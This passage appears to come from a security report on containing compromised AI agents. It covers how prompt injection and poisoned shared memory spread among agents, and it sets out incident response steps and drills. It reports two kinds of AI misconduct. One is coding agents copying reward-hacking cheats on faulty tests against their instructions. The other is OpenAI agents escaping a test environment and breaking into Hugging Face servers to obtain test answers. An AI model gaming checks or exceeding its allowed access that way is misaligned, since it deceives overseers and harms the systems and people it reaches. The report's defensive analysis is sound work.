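A simple model shows when such an infection grows. Suppose each compromised agent reaches $c$ others and compromises each one with probability $p$. On average it then compromises

$$R = cp$$

new agents. With $c = 5$ and $p = 0.3$, $R$ is 1.5 and the spread can grow. It may also die out early, since there is a 17 percent chance that the first agent compromises none of its five contacts ($0.7^5$). With $c = 2$, $R$ is 0.6, and one compromise leads to an average total, itself included, of

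$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.6} = 2.5.$$

A company can lower $c$ by restricting which agents may contact each other, and lower $p$ by separating instructions from data. At the 63 percent success rate in Zhang and colleagues' trials, $R$ is 1.26 even with only two contacts per agent. With one contact, $R$ is 0.63 and a compromise reaches 2.7 agents on average. The success rate includes up to three attempts on each target, so blocking repeated attempts should lower it.

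A single average can hide growth between different kinds of agents. Suppose each compromised mail agent compromises an average of 0.5 other mail agents and 0.6 coding agents, and each compromised coding agent compromises an average of 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 mail agents. The compromise would die out within either group alone, but across both groups each compromised agent leads to an average of 1.1 new ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case, in which isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces the combined value from 1.092 to 0.381. Those numbers are also invented, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how well the controls work.

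### Why shared memory breaks the model

The model assumes that a compromised agent contacts a certain number of others, once each. With shared memory, the agent writes a single note that every agent using the memory may read. If 200 agents read a poisoned note and each has a 30 percent chance of following it, the note compromises 60 of them on average. Even at 1 percent, it compromises two on average. Restricting direct messages between agents does not change these numbers.

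The note also remains after the agent that wrote it is gone, so an agent that ignores it once may read it again. If each reading independently had a 30 percent chance of compromising the agent, five readings would compromise it with a probability of 83 percent ($1 - 0.7^5$). Agents that the company starts later can read the note too, and an agent that the company has cleaned can be compromised again.

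*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar process in which contaminated text enters the tasks and notes that an agent stores and regularly rereads. The text can influence what the agent later posts in a shared channel, where other agents read it and store their own versions. The infected agent never has to choose a target, so counting its direct contacts would understate how far the attack can spread.

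A company should therefore treat the memory as a component that can itself be compromised, and count everyone who reads it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends checking entries before agents can store them, quarantining suspicious ones and signing the store. Ten of the 15 academic designs for AI trading systems it examined pass free text between agents, and four of the published programs write to memory without checking the content. Signing helps identify who wrote an entry, but a hijacked agent can still sign a poisoned one. Agents that only need to read the memory shouldn't be able to write to it.

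### Behaviour that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also influence each other when nobody has hijacked them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calls this "propagation without compromise" and gives the example of market prices, which some agents help to set and others react to. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies goals and ideas that agents pass on by persuading each other in ordinary messages. In its experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the first agent an idea, which did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

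*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads among coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass the tests and required agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

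In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

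That comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied their neighbours, because after the first round Vaid didn't control which agents had a cheating neighbour. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence because they changed one thing at a time. In one, adding a single accepted cheat to the team's shared record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, because the rejected code remained visible. Removing rejected code from the record might help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

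Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In the networks, the warnings held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30 percent. In a smaller experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, but 82 percent cheated if the record showed that it had been accepted.

The networks used only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the difference between models may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how readily agents would copy a forbidden shortcut in customer service or accounting.

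Copied behaviour differs from a compromise because no attacker controls the agents. A hijacked agent pursues the attacker's goal and may act differently when new instructions arrive. Vaid's agents had found a forbidden way to complete their own task, and all 3,055 followed the rule when the networks moved on to another problem.

The habit of cheating can last longer within a single conversation. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

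Revoking tokens or blocking an outside address won't stop agents from copying each other. The company has to correct the faulty test and restart affected agents with a fresh context. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat never enters the record as an approved example.

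## Detecting, stopping and recovering from a compromise

Narrow permissions, network rules and payment checks limit what a hijacked support agent can do, but some attacks will get past them. The company then has to stop the attack and get the agent safely back to work, usually in this order:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Decide whether to act, and how strongly.
3. Cut off the agent's access.
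4. Preserve the evidence.
5. Remove whatever the attacker left behind.
6. Verify that the agent and the systems it touched are clean.
7. Restart.

The response to an ordinary incident follows nearly the same order. Open Security Architecture, a collection of security designs, lists similar stages, and CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) set out standard procedures for US agencies. According to solomonneas.dev's *Agent Incident Runbook*, a practitioner's guide, most mistakes come from taking the right actions in the wrong order, such as reading logs while the agent is still running or restoring the data before saving a copy of the damage.

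### Noticing and deciding

The company's first warning might be a blocked connection or a refund request with no matching order. The company can also plant decoy customer records that no real ticket would lead to, so any attempt to read one raises an alert. For attacks run by AI tools, CISA suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security software and unusual outgoing traffic. Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first, so NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving affected third parties a way to report it.

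A model can also monitor the agent's logs, but Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. An alert on a decoy record doesn't need a model, so an attacker can't prevent the alert by manipulating one.

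Responders usually have to act before they know the cause. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (Synergetic Solutions, 2026) presents a discussion exercise on this problem. A fictional 35-person company's support agent starts reading and editing the records of customers who weren't mentioned in its tickets. Its credential gives access to every customer's data and should have expired months ago. The agent might be malfunctioning, an outsider might have the credential, or a customer might have typed a prompt injection into a ticket.

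Revoking the credential and stopping the agent would interrupt the attack in all three cases, so the team can do both before diagnosing the cause. The cause matters more for the clean-up, when the team needs to find out where the thief got a stolen key or, after an injection, search other tickets and the agent's memory for the same text.

### What cutting off an agent involves

Stopping the agent's process isn't enough to contain a compromise. NHIMG, which trains companies to manage software identities, warns that a stopped agent may leave behind valid secrets and active permissions. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a checklist for someone who may be responding alone at night, recommends revoking the agent's credentials at the services that accept them.

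A full cut-off has five parts, and each leaves something open if the company misses it.

| Action | What survives without it |
|---|---|
| Stop the process and anything that restarts it | The agent continues with the data and access it already has |
| Revoke every token | A thief can use copies from another machine |
| Close network access | Programs the attacker started can send data out and fetch new instructions |
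| Freeze shared memory | Other agents read the poisoned notes, and so does the cleaned agent when it restarts |
| Warn connected agents | The finance agent pays the false refunds already in its queue |

The warning should go to the software that runs the other agents, which can then hold any requests from the support agent. A warning sent as a message to their models would be easy to ignore or forge.

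Blocking an account from signing in again may not stop an attacker who is already signed in, according to the FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that run essential services. The guide recommends checking service accounts and application tokens as well. Companies also hesitate to revoke a credential if they don't know which systems depend on it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found that 64 percent of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). An up-to-date record of what each account does makes it much easier to revoke its credentials quickly.

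If the agent runs on a vendor's platform, the company may need the vendor's help to detect, stop or recover from a compromise. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) treats the responsibilities of AI providers and their customers separately. The FBI suggests asking a provider in advance what it blocks on its own, what it only reports, and whether disabling an account also ends the account's open sessions in every application.

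### Saving the evidence

The team should cut off the agent's access without waiting to collect evidence. Revoking a token at the customer database, for example, doesn't change anything on the agent's machine. Killing the agent's process, however, destroys evidence, because the model's context and any programs the attacker started may exist only in working memory. If possible, the team should pause the agent's environment, save a copy of its disk and memory, and then shut it down.

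For an agent, the team also needs the full text the model processed, the tool calls it requested and the approvals it received. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* recommends keeping the identifiers of the session, the approval and the account behind each tool. An investigator can use these to trace a false refund to the ticket that caused it. CISA advises teams to practise collecting disk images and memory captures, and the FBI recommends keeping sign-in and administrative logs for at least 90 days.

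### The race against the attacker

Breakout time is the time from an attacker's first access to their first lateral movement. Containment time is the time from that first access until the company has stopped any further spread. If containment time is shorter than breakout time, the attacker never gets past the first system.

The FBI cites a security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they compromised to others. In the fastest quarter of intrusions in another firm's investigations that year, the intruders began stealing data within 72 minutes.

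Suppose the support agent's company needs 4 minutes to detect an attack, 20 for an analyst to assess it (triage), 15 to get a manager's approval and 5 to carry out the cut-off. Containment takes 44 minutes, and by then the average attacker has had 15 minutes to move around. If the company has approved the cut-off in advance for certain alerts, it can skip triage and approval for those alerts, and containment takes 9 minutes.

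Beating the average doesn't mean beating every attacker. Suppose breakout times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long. With a mean of 29 minutes, the share of attackers who break out before containment at $T$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-T/29}.$$

| Response | Containment time | Attackers who have already moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and approval during the incident | 44 minutes | 78% |
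| Preapproved, but old tokens last 15 minutes longer | 24 minutes | 56% |
| Preapproved | 9 minutes | 27% |
| Preapproved, with an automated cut-off that takes 1 minute | 5 minutes | 16% |

The real distribution may differ considerably, so the percentages only illustrate how much a delay of minutes could matter. The second row applies when services accept a revoked token until it expires, so the attack continues until the last token stops working, however quickly the team revokes access.

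The last row assumes that software completes the whole cut-off in one minute. Stopping the model's output is only part of the cut-off, because it doesn't revoke any tokens.

Preapproval also helps much less if detection is slow. If the company takes four hours to notice the attack, removing triage and approval shortens the time to containment from 280 minutes to 245, about 12 percent. A company in that position should improve its alerts first.

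### Is breakout time still the right measure?

Breakout time is a useful measure when an intruder moves from one machine to the next. A hijacked support agent can reach another system within seconds by sending a request to the finance agent, faster than any response team can act. Barriers built beforehand therefore have to contain the attacker during the first minutes, while the response limits how long the attack can continue.

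How much a faster response helps depends on how quickly the agent can do damage. If the customer database releases at most 50 records an hour, the attacker gets about 37 records in 44 minutes and 8 in 9 minutes. If the database has no limit and the agent can read ten records a second, the attacker gets 26,400 records in 44 minutes and 5,400 in 9 minutes. A company with a strict limit can therefore respond more slowly and carefully.

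Attackers' own AI agents cause a different problem for the measure. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike, which has long published breakout times, is moving away from them. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike described, an attacker's agent switched tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes from the server that manages the network's logins. A team that took 44 minutes to respond would have been far too late to prevent the theft.

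CrowdStrike could watch this attacker and three others because all four had left their tools exposed on the internet, so more careful attackers may work differently. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* reports that attackers' use of AI agents lags behind what the technology allows. The 29-minute average is probably still a fair guide to most intrusions, but a poor one for the fastest.

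Columbus lists six possible replacements for breakout time, but nobody has agreed on one. Agent revocation time seems the most useful for a defender because a company can measure it in a test without waiting for an attack.

### Who may act without asking

On 30 November 2026, CISA published an alert about attack tools built on AI agents, including ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike. CISA had responded to "numerous" US incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The alert does not give the number of incidents or their outcomes, so it shows that these attacks are happening but not how common they are.

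The tools rely on familiar techniques but let attackers attack more organisations at once, through more routes. CISA's advice is therefore mostly familiar, including faster patching, minimal permissions and segmented networks. CISA also tells organisations to name people who may take containment actions during an incident, and to approve and test those actions beforehand.

CISA refers readers to two similar warnings, an alert from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* and a Canadian advisory on attackers' growing use of automated and AI-enabled tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also contributed to the US alert.

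The FBI's guide, part of a programme called Countershift, turns the advice about authority into tasks for a single week. The company picks one essential service and lists which protections act automatically, what the person on call may do alone, and who decides if the usual approver can't be reached. The service's owner keeps the power to take it offline, but writes down the conditions for doing so in advance. For the support agent, the list might look like this:

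- An alert on a decoy record automatically stops the agent and revokes its tokens.
- The person on call may freeze refunds or shared memory without asking anyone.
- Only the head of support may shut down the whole ticket system, and a named deputy decides if she doesn't answer within five minutes.

Naming people to respond to a compromise doesn't help if none of them is available when it happens. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which sells microsegmentation, says that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. He wants the government to help fund shared, round-the-clock monitoring. Harry Thomas of Frenos adds that someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting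 the water supply. Until shared monitoring is available, a small organisation has to rely more on automatic actions or give an outside provider written authority to act.

### When the alarm is false

Automatic action will sometimes stop legitimate work because some alarms are false. Suppose the support agent handles 500 tickets a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.2 percent of them, or one a day. If attackers hijack the agent twice a year, only about one alarm in 180 is genuine. If every alarm stops the agent for half an hour, the company loses about 180 hours of service a year to false alarms.

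An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose to shut down customer support. Anyone can file a ticket, so the attacker would only have to file one with suspicious text every half hour.

Graded responses reduce both problems. Agent Axiom suggests measures such as freezing a single tool, requiring approval for its use, or switching to stricter rules. The support agent's company could use three grades of response.

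| Trigger | Response | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious text in one ticket | Set that ticket aside for a person | Everything else |
| An unusual refund request | Hold all refunds until a person has looked | Answers to customers |
| Use of a decoy record, or two independent warnings at once | Full cut-off | Staff answer tickets by hand |

If only 5 percent of the false alarms reach the highest grade, the company has about 18 full stops a year and loses 9 hours of service to them. But a real attack that triggers only one mild warning will run for longer, so the company should set a low threshold for holding actions that could do serious harm and can wait. For example, holding a refund for ten minutes annoys a customer slightly, but the company may be unable to recover a false refund.

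The FBI recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections and giving each a review time. Some can expire automatically, while others should stay until someone confirms the danger has passed. The FBI considers a restricted mode safer than a full stop for some industrial systems. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends making a decision tree for each system, based on what the company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

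### Removing what persists

After the cut-off, the attacker may still have ways back in. On an ordinary server these include new accounts, scheduled jobs and altered programs. An agent adds several more:

- notes in its own memory and in shared memory;
- changes to its instructions, settings or list of tools;
- tokens it obtained for sub-agents, which may outlive its own;
- requests waiting in other agents' queues;
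- false data in business systems, such as a supplier's new bank account.

The last of these is easy to miss because it looks like normal work. If it is missed, the company can still pay the attacker next month, even after fully cleaning the agent.

The simplest way to clean an agent's memory is to restore a copy from before the attack. If the attacker planted the first note nine days ago, this also erases nine days of legitimate notes. A company that records where each note came from can instead remove only those that derive from the attacker's ticket. That works only if the records are complete, so restoring the older copy is safer for an agent that makes payments.

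The *Agent Incident Runbook* warns against replacing a token but leaving the old one in a service's settings file. The service will fail when it next tries to use the old token if someone has revoked it, and a stolen copy will still work if no one has. The runbook also says that a better prompt should not be the permanent fix, because the agent could still take the same harmful action if other text led its model to it.

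### Verifying before the restart

A search that finds no sign of the attacker may have missed something. A readiness questionnaire from SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. To prove it, the company needs a record from before the attack to compare against, such as cryptographic fingerprints of the agent's code and settings, stored where the agent can't change them. If it has no such record, it should rebuild the agent from a trusted source.

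The team can then give the rebuilt agent the original malicious ticket in a test environment. If the model resists the attack, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe, because the next attacker will use different wording. A stronger test is to make the agent request the false refund and confirm that the payment check blocks it.

Verification is also one of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The agencies sort them into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The only recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The agencies also want organisations to build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent. They call for a policy that specifies how to respond to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces it automatically.

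Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This can fit with the FBI's advice to let people act without waiting, because an executive can approve the conditions for an emergency stop months in advance, and a restart is less urgent. A company could reasonably let a junior employee stop the support agent and require a senior one to turn it back on.

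The restart can happen in stages. The support agent might first draft replies for staff to send, then send its own, and a week later regain the ability to request refunds.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for AI developers, and their definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection. Hijacking a support agent that way would therefore not count as an incident, but the steps for stopping and restarting the agent would be much the same.

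Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept their reports, but those are tasks for the organisation whose agent caused the harm. A company that an outside agent has broken into needs its own plan. SANS suggests the plan should cover whom to call at the vendor, what to request, and what the company owes its customers. The responsible agent's logs seem the most important thing to request, because the victim can't reconstruct them.

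### Drills that start inside

A company can test all of this without waiting for an attacker to get in. In an assumed-compromise drill, a tester simply receives control of the support agent's environment and a working token. The tester then does what an attacker might do, using harmless stand-ins:

1. Copy the token to a laptop and request a test customer's record every second.
2. Try to open billing and the code repository.
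3. Leave a marked note in shared memory.
4. Ask the finance agent for a $1 refund to a test account.
5. Start a small program that contacts an outside server the company owns.

The response team sees only the alerts. The drill ends when all five have stopped working. The tester's log then shows how long containment took and what the team missed.

Some drills should take place at night, with the usual approver out of reach. The FBI wants evidence that the deputy made the decision alone and that at least one automatic protection took effect. SANS also asks whether a company has practised handling two or more serious incidents in the same week, and whether it could switch to another AI model if its provider refused to process files from an attack. Security staff increasingly use models to analyse malicious code, and a provider's safeguards might wrongly flag those staff as attackers.

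Between drills, a program can try the forbidden connections. The data centre with 20 zones has 380 ordered pairs, which the program can test in under seven minutes at one second each. The program should also try a few permitted connections. Otherwise, a broken test program that can't connect to anything would report that every forbidden connection is blocked.

The FBI recommends timing a revocation on a practice account with a session already open, so that the test covers both new sign-ins and existing access. The tester keeps sending requests to every service during the revocation and records the last one that each service accepted. The slowest service matters most, because an attacker will use whichever one still works. If the company wants 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of revocations finish on time, it needs 59 tests with no failures ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$). A program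 can run that many in a few days.

An auditor needs criteria that two people would apply the same way. The time limits below are based on the invented 9-minute target, and a company would set its own.

| Test | Pass | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed-compromise drill | All five of the tester's actions stop working within 9 minutes, with the usual approver unreachable | The tester's log and the team's log |
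| Forbidden connections | Every attempt fails and raises an alert, and the permitted connections work | The program's output and the current rules |
| Timed revocation | No service accepts an old token or session more than 5 minutes after the order | The last accepted request at each service |
| Shared memory | No agent reads the marked note after the freeze | The memory's access log |
| False alarm | The named person reverses the cut-off within 15 minutes, and staff can complete an everyday task | A record of who reversed it and when |
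| Restart | The payment check refuses the replayed refund, and the agent's files match their stored fingerprints | Test results and a signed approval |

A criterion such as "the company has an incident response plan" would be easier to meet but would show almost nothing about containment. Results from other organisations aren't a good substitute either. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that two of CISA's own simulated attacks ended very differently.

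The auditor should choose the date of the drill and some of the connections to test. A team that chooses all the connections itself will tend to pick ones it has already fixed.

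## What recorded incidents show about containment

In a real incident, unlike a drill, the attacker chooses the time and route, and any damage to the company is real. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, thieves stole the tokens of an AI chat application called Drift, and hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools on their way to its wallets. AI agents played no known part in the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, but those attacks allow a comparison between companies that cut off their systems at different stages.

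### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, and its servers automatically process files that strangers upload. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into those servers while looking for material that would help them solve their test tasks.

The agents got in with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies two flaws that let such a dataset run code on a worker, one of the servers that process uploads. The agents then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials, and used them to enter several internal clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers together. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 workers. They also gained administrator-level control of one cluster, created a highly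 privileged container in another, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The boundary between an untrusted file and the software that reads it failed first. Flaws of that kind are hard to rule out, so the extent of the compromise depended heavily on what a hijacked worker could reach. It could reach the machine's credentials, which gave access to other clusters. If each worker had run in its own small virtual machine with no lasting credentials, the same two flaws would probably have given the agents much less access.

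Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also verified that its container images and published software packages were clean, a stronger finding. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists what the agents accessed, including an internal database, service credentials and five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test tasks.

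It isn't clear how much of the rest was protected by a barrier, because the agents wanted test answers and had little reason to alter anyone's models. According to Dubach, they had also obtained write permissions, so a criminal with the same access might have done more damage.

The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that they had administrator control of multiple clusters in under 13 hours, although OpenAI's report mentions such control of only one. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the recorded actions by day:

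| Day | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through the clusters and network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 60 percent of these actions took place on the Saturday. A response that night would have been too late to protect the clusters, but it would probably have protected most of the source code.

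Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. Thirteen hours is far longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes. Someone on call that Saturday might have stopped the agents before they controlled a cluster.

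OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, six days after the activity at Hugging Face had ended. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, but Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison notes that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face therefore had to contain the attack without help from the company whose agents were carrying it out. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Modal Labs, another technology company, had also reported access by an OpenAI agent.

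During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands, a problem the SANS questionnaire anticipates. It switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis then took hours instead of days and that none of the credentials in the logs left the company.

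Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters. OpenAI plans stricter network and access controls across its research systems, automated security tests, a centralised incident response process and closer monitoring, including of its models' written reasoning. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Neither company reports measuring how much these changes would have reduced the damage.

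### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat application that companies use to talk to potential customers. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support cases.

The attackers got the tokens without having to trick the chatbot. Particle.news' *Salesloft Traces Drift Data-Theft Campaign to March GitHub Breach* reports that they had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, then reached Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens from there. BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* cites Google's finding that they used the tokens to take data from hundreds of Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August.

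Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid. Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the thieves also had refresh tokens and bypassed multi-factor login completely. Short-lived access tokens would have helped little, because the thieves could have used the refresh tokens to get new ones.

The stolen data was mostly business contact details and the text of support cases, but it also included keys to other cloud services. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests, and the attackers searched for them. A map of Drift's reach would have had to include every system whose keys appeared in the support cases.

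HEAL Security reports that the attackers did not breach Salesloft's main platform, so at least one boundary inside the supplier apparently held. Salesloft took Drift offline, replaced its credentials and strengthened the separation between its systems.

Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. That was 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last theft Google recorded, so the revocation protected little of the Salesforce data the thieves were after. The alliance also reports that the attackers created a new user account in early September, which could have let them back in without the tokens.

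Some organisations may have been exposed through a product they no longer used. BeyondMachines' *SpyCloud confirms data exposure in Salesloft Drift supply chain attack* reports that the thieves may have taken customer data belonging to SpyCloud, a security company and former customer of Salesloft and Drift. Cancelling a contract doesn't necessarily revoke the supplier's tokens, so organisations should revoke them when they end any such service.

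### Why Okta lost nothing

Okta also used Drift, but the IP address restriction on its Salesforce account blocked the stolen token. Its security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop of a "short burst of attempts" from outside the approved addresses, and Okta confirmed in a statement that its logs recorded them.

By contrast, the security and systems management software company Tanium said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily that the attackers had obtained its credentials from Drift and "had limited access to our Salesforce data". Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks were also victims.

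The Drift theft comes close to a natural experiment on address restrictions. In a planned experiment, researchers would assign the restrictions to some companies at random, attack all the companies in the same way, and compare the losses. A natural experiment is a real event that allows a similar comparison. In the Drift case, the attackers stole the tokens from the supplier, so a customer's own defences had no influence on whether its token was stolen. The same group then tried tokens for the same service within the same few weeks.

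However, companies that go to the trouble of setting up the restrictions may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. CyberScoop explains that many companies skip the restrictions because the setup is manual and laborious and needs input from every supplier. Okta also had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses. Several security companies were among the victims, which weakens the case that greater care explains part of the difference but doesn't rule it out.

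Okta's logs record which control refused the connection, so they are better evidence than the comparison, and good evidence, that the restriction stopped these attempts. They are much weaker evidence of how many of the 700 victims it would have protected. The thieves had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from approved addresses. Token binding could have stopped such requests only if the thieves had no access to the key.

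In late October 2025, attackers stole tokens in a similar way from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again reported no impact. This second case adds some support, but it involves the same company, so anything else Okta does well could have helped both times. A stronger test would compare many Drift customers with and without restrictions, including those that never made a public statement.

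### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the hot wallets of Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Hot wallets are connected to the internet so that the exchange can pay customers quickly. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

On 3 November, Binance published its first reconstruction of the attack. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) describe five main steps.

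1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team ("A") clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for managing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.
2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer ("B") to download a programming assignment onto his work computer. It contained malware that his security software didn't detect.
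3. On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to get into the computers of A and a third engineer ("C"). On A's computer they found a token for deploying containers.
4. On 29 October, they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script that reached the service that signs Binance's transactions.
5. The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers.

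The June investigation followed the usual response to an infected computer and apparently worked for that computer, but the attackers still knew who worked on the wallets. A company that finds an intruder on one engineer's machine should warn the engineer's colleagues, since they may be the next targets.

The attackers used the AI tool to get from a single infected computer to people who could deploy software near the wallets. Without it, they would have needed another route to A and C. Muncaster and Radar Digital don't describe what access the tool had or whether the attack required its model to follow malicious instructions. The attackers may have hijacked the model, or just used a program that was already allowed to act on other people's machines.

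Commentators disagree about how much the tool mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write software from a description. He bases this partly on the June infection, which happened while the engineer was trying to install an AI coding assistant. But the malicious advertisement offered a tampered copy of an ordinary tool, and Binance removed the infection months before the theft.

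Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the only new part of the attack was its use of the victim's own AI tool. The rest did not require a model, he says, and consisted of a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

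Segal is right about the techniques, but an attack that uses old techniques can still depend on access that a company granted because of AI. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance's co-CEO, Yi He, said the company had loosened some staff permissions during its AI push and would now tighten them. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its article doesn't connect those permissions to the theft. If they were connected, AI contributed mainly by leading Binance to grant access that let a single infected computer reach more.

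Several controls might have interrupted the attack. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, which would have kept the fake assignment off B's work computer. The deployment token still worked nine days after the attackers found it, and they used it from a different computer. A short-lived token or a key tied to A's computer could have stopped that use. But the attackers also controlled A's computer and might have obtained a new token there.

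Binance found no sign that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secrets needed to sign transactions. The attackers could get transactions signed without the keys. CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks they may have hijacked the system that triggers releases of money from the vault. That would make the signing service a confused deputy, since it accepted requests from a container that should not have been making them. An independent hourly limit on the amount the service could sign for would have capped the loss regardless of who made the requests.

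Suspending withdrawals didn't stop the theft, because the attackers could move money without going through Binance's normal withdrawal system. They had used an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate rights to a program. The exchange had to develop a procedure to revoke those rights. Its keys were split among several systems, which makes them harder to steal but meant no single key could cancel the delegation. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, and Binance completed the revocation for one of the wallets at 00:10.

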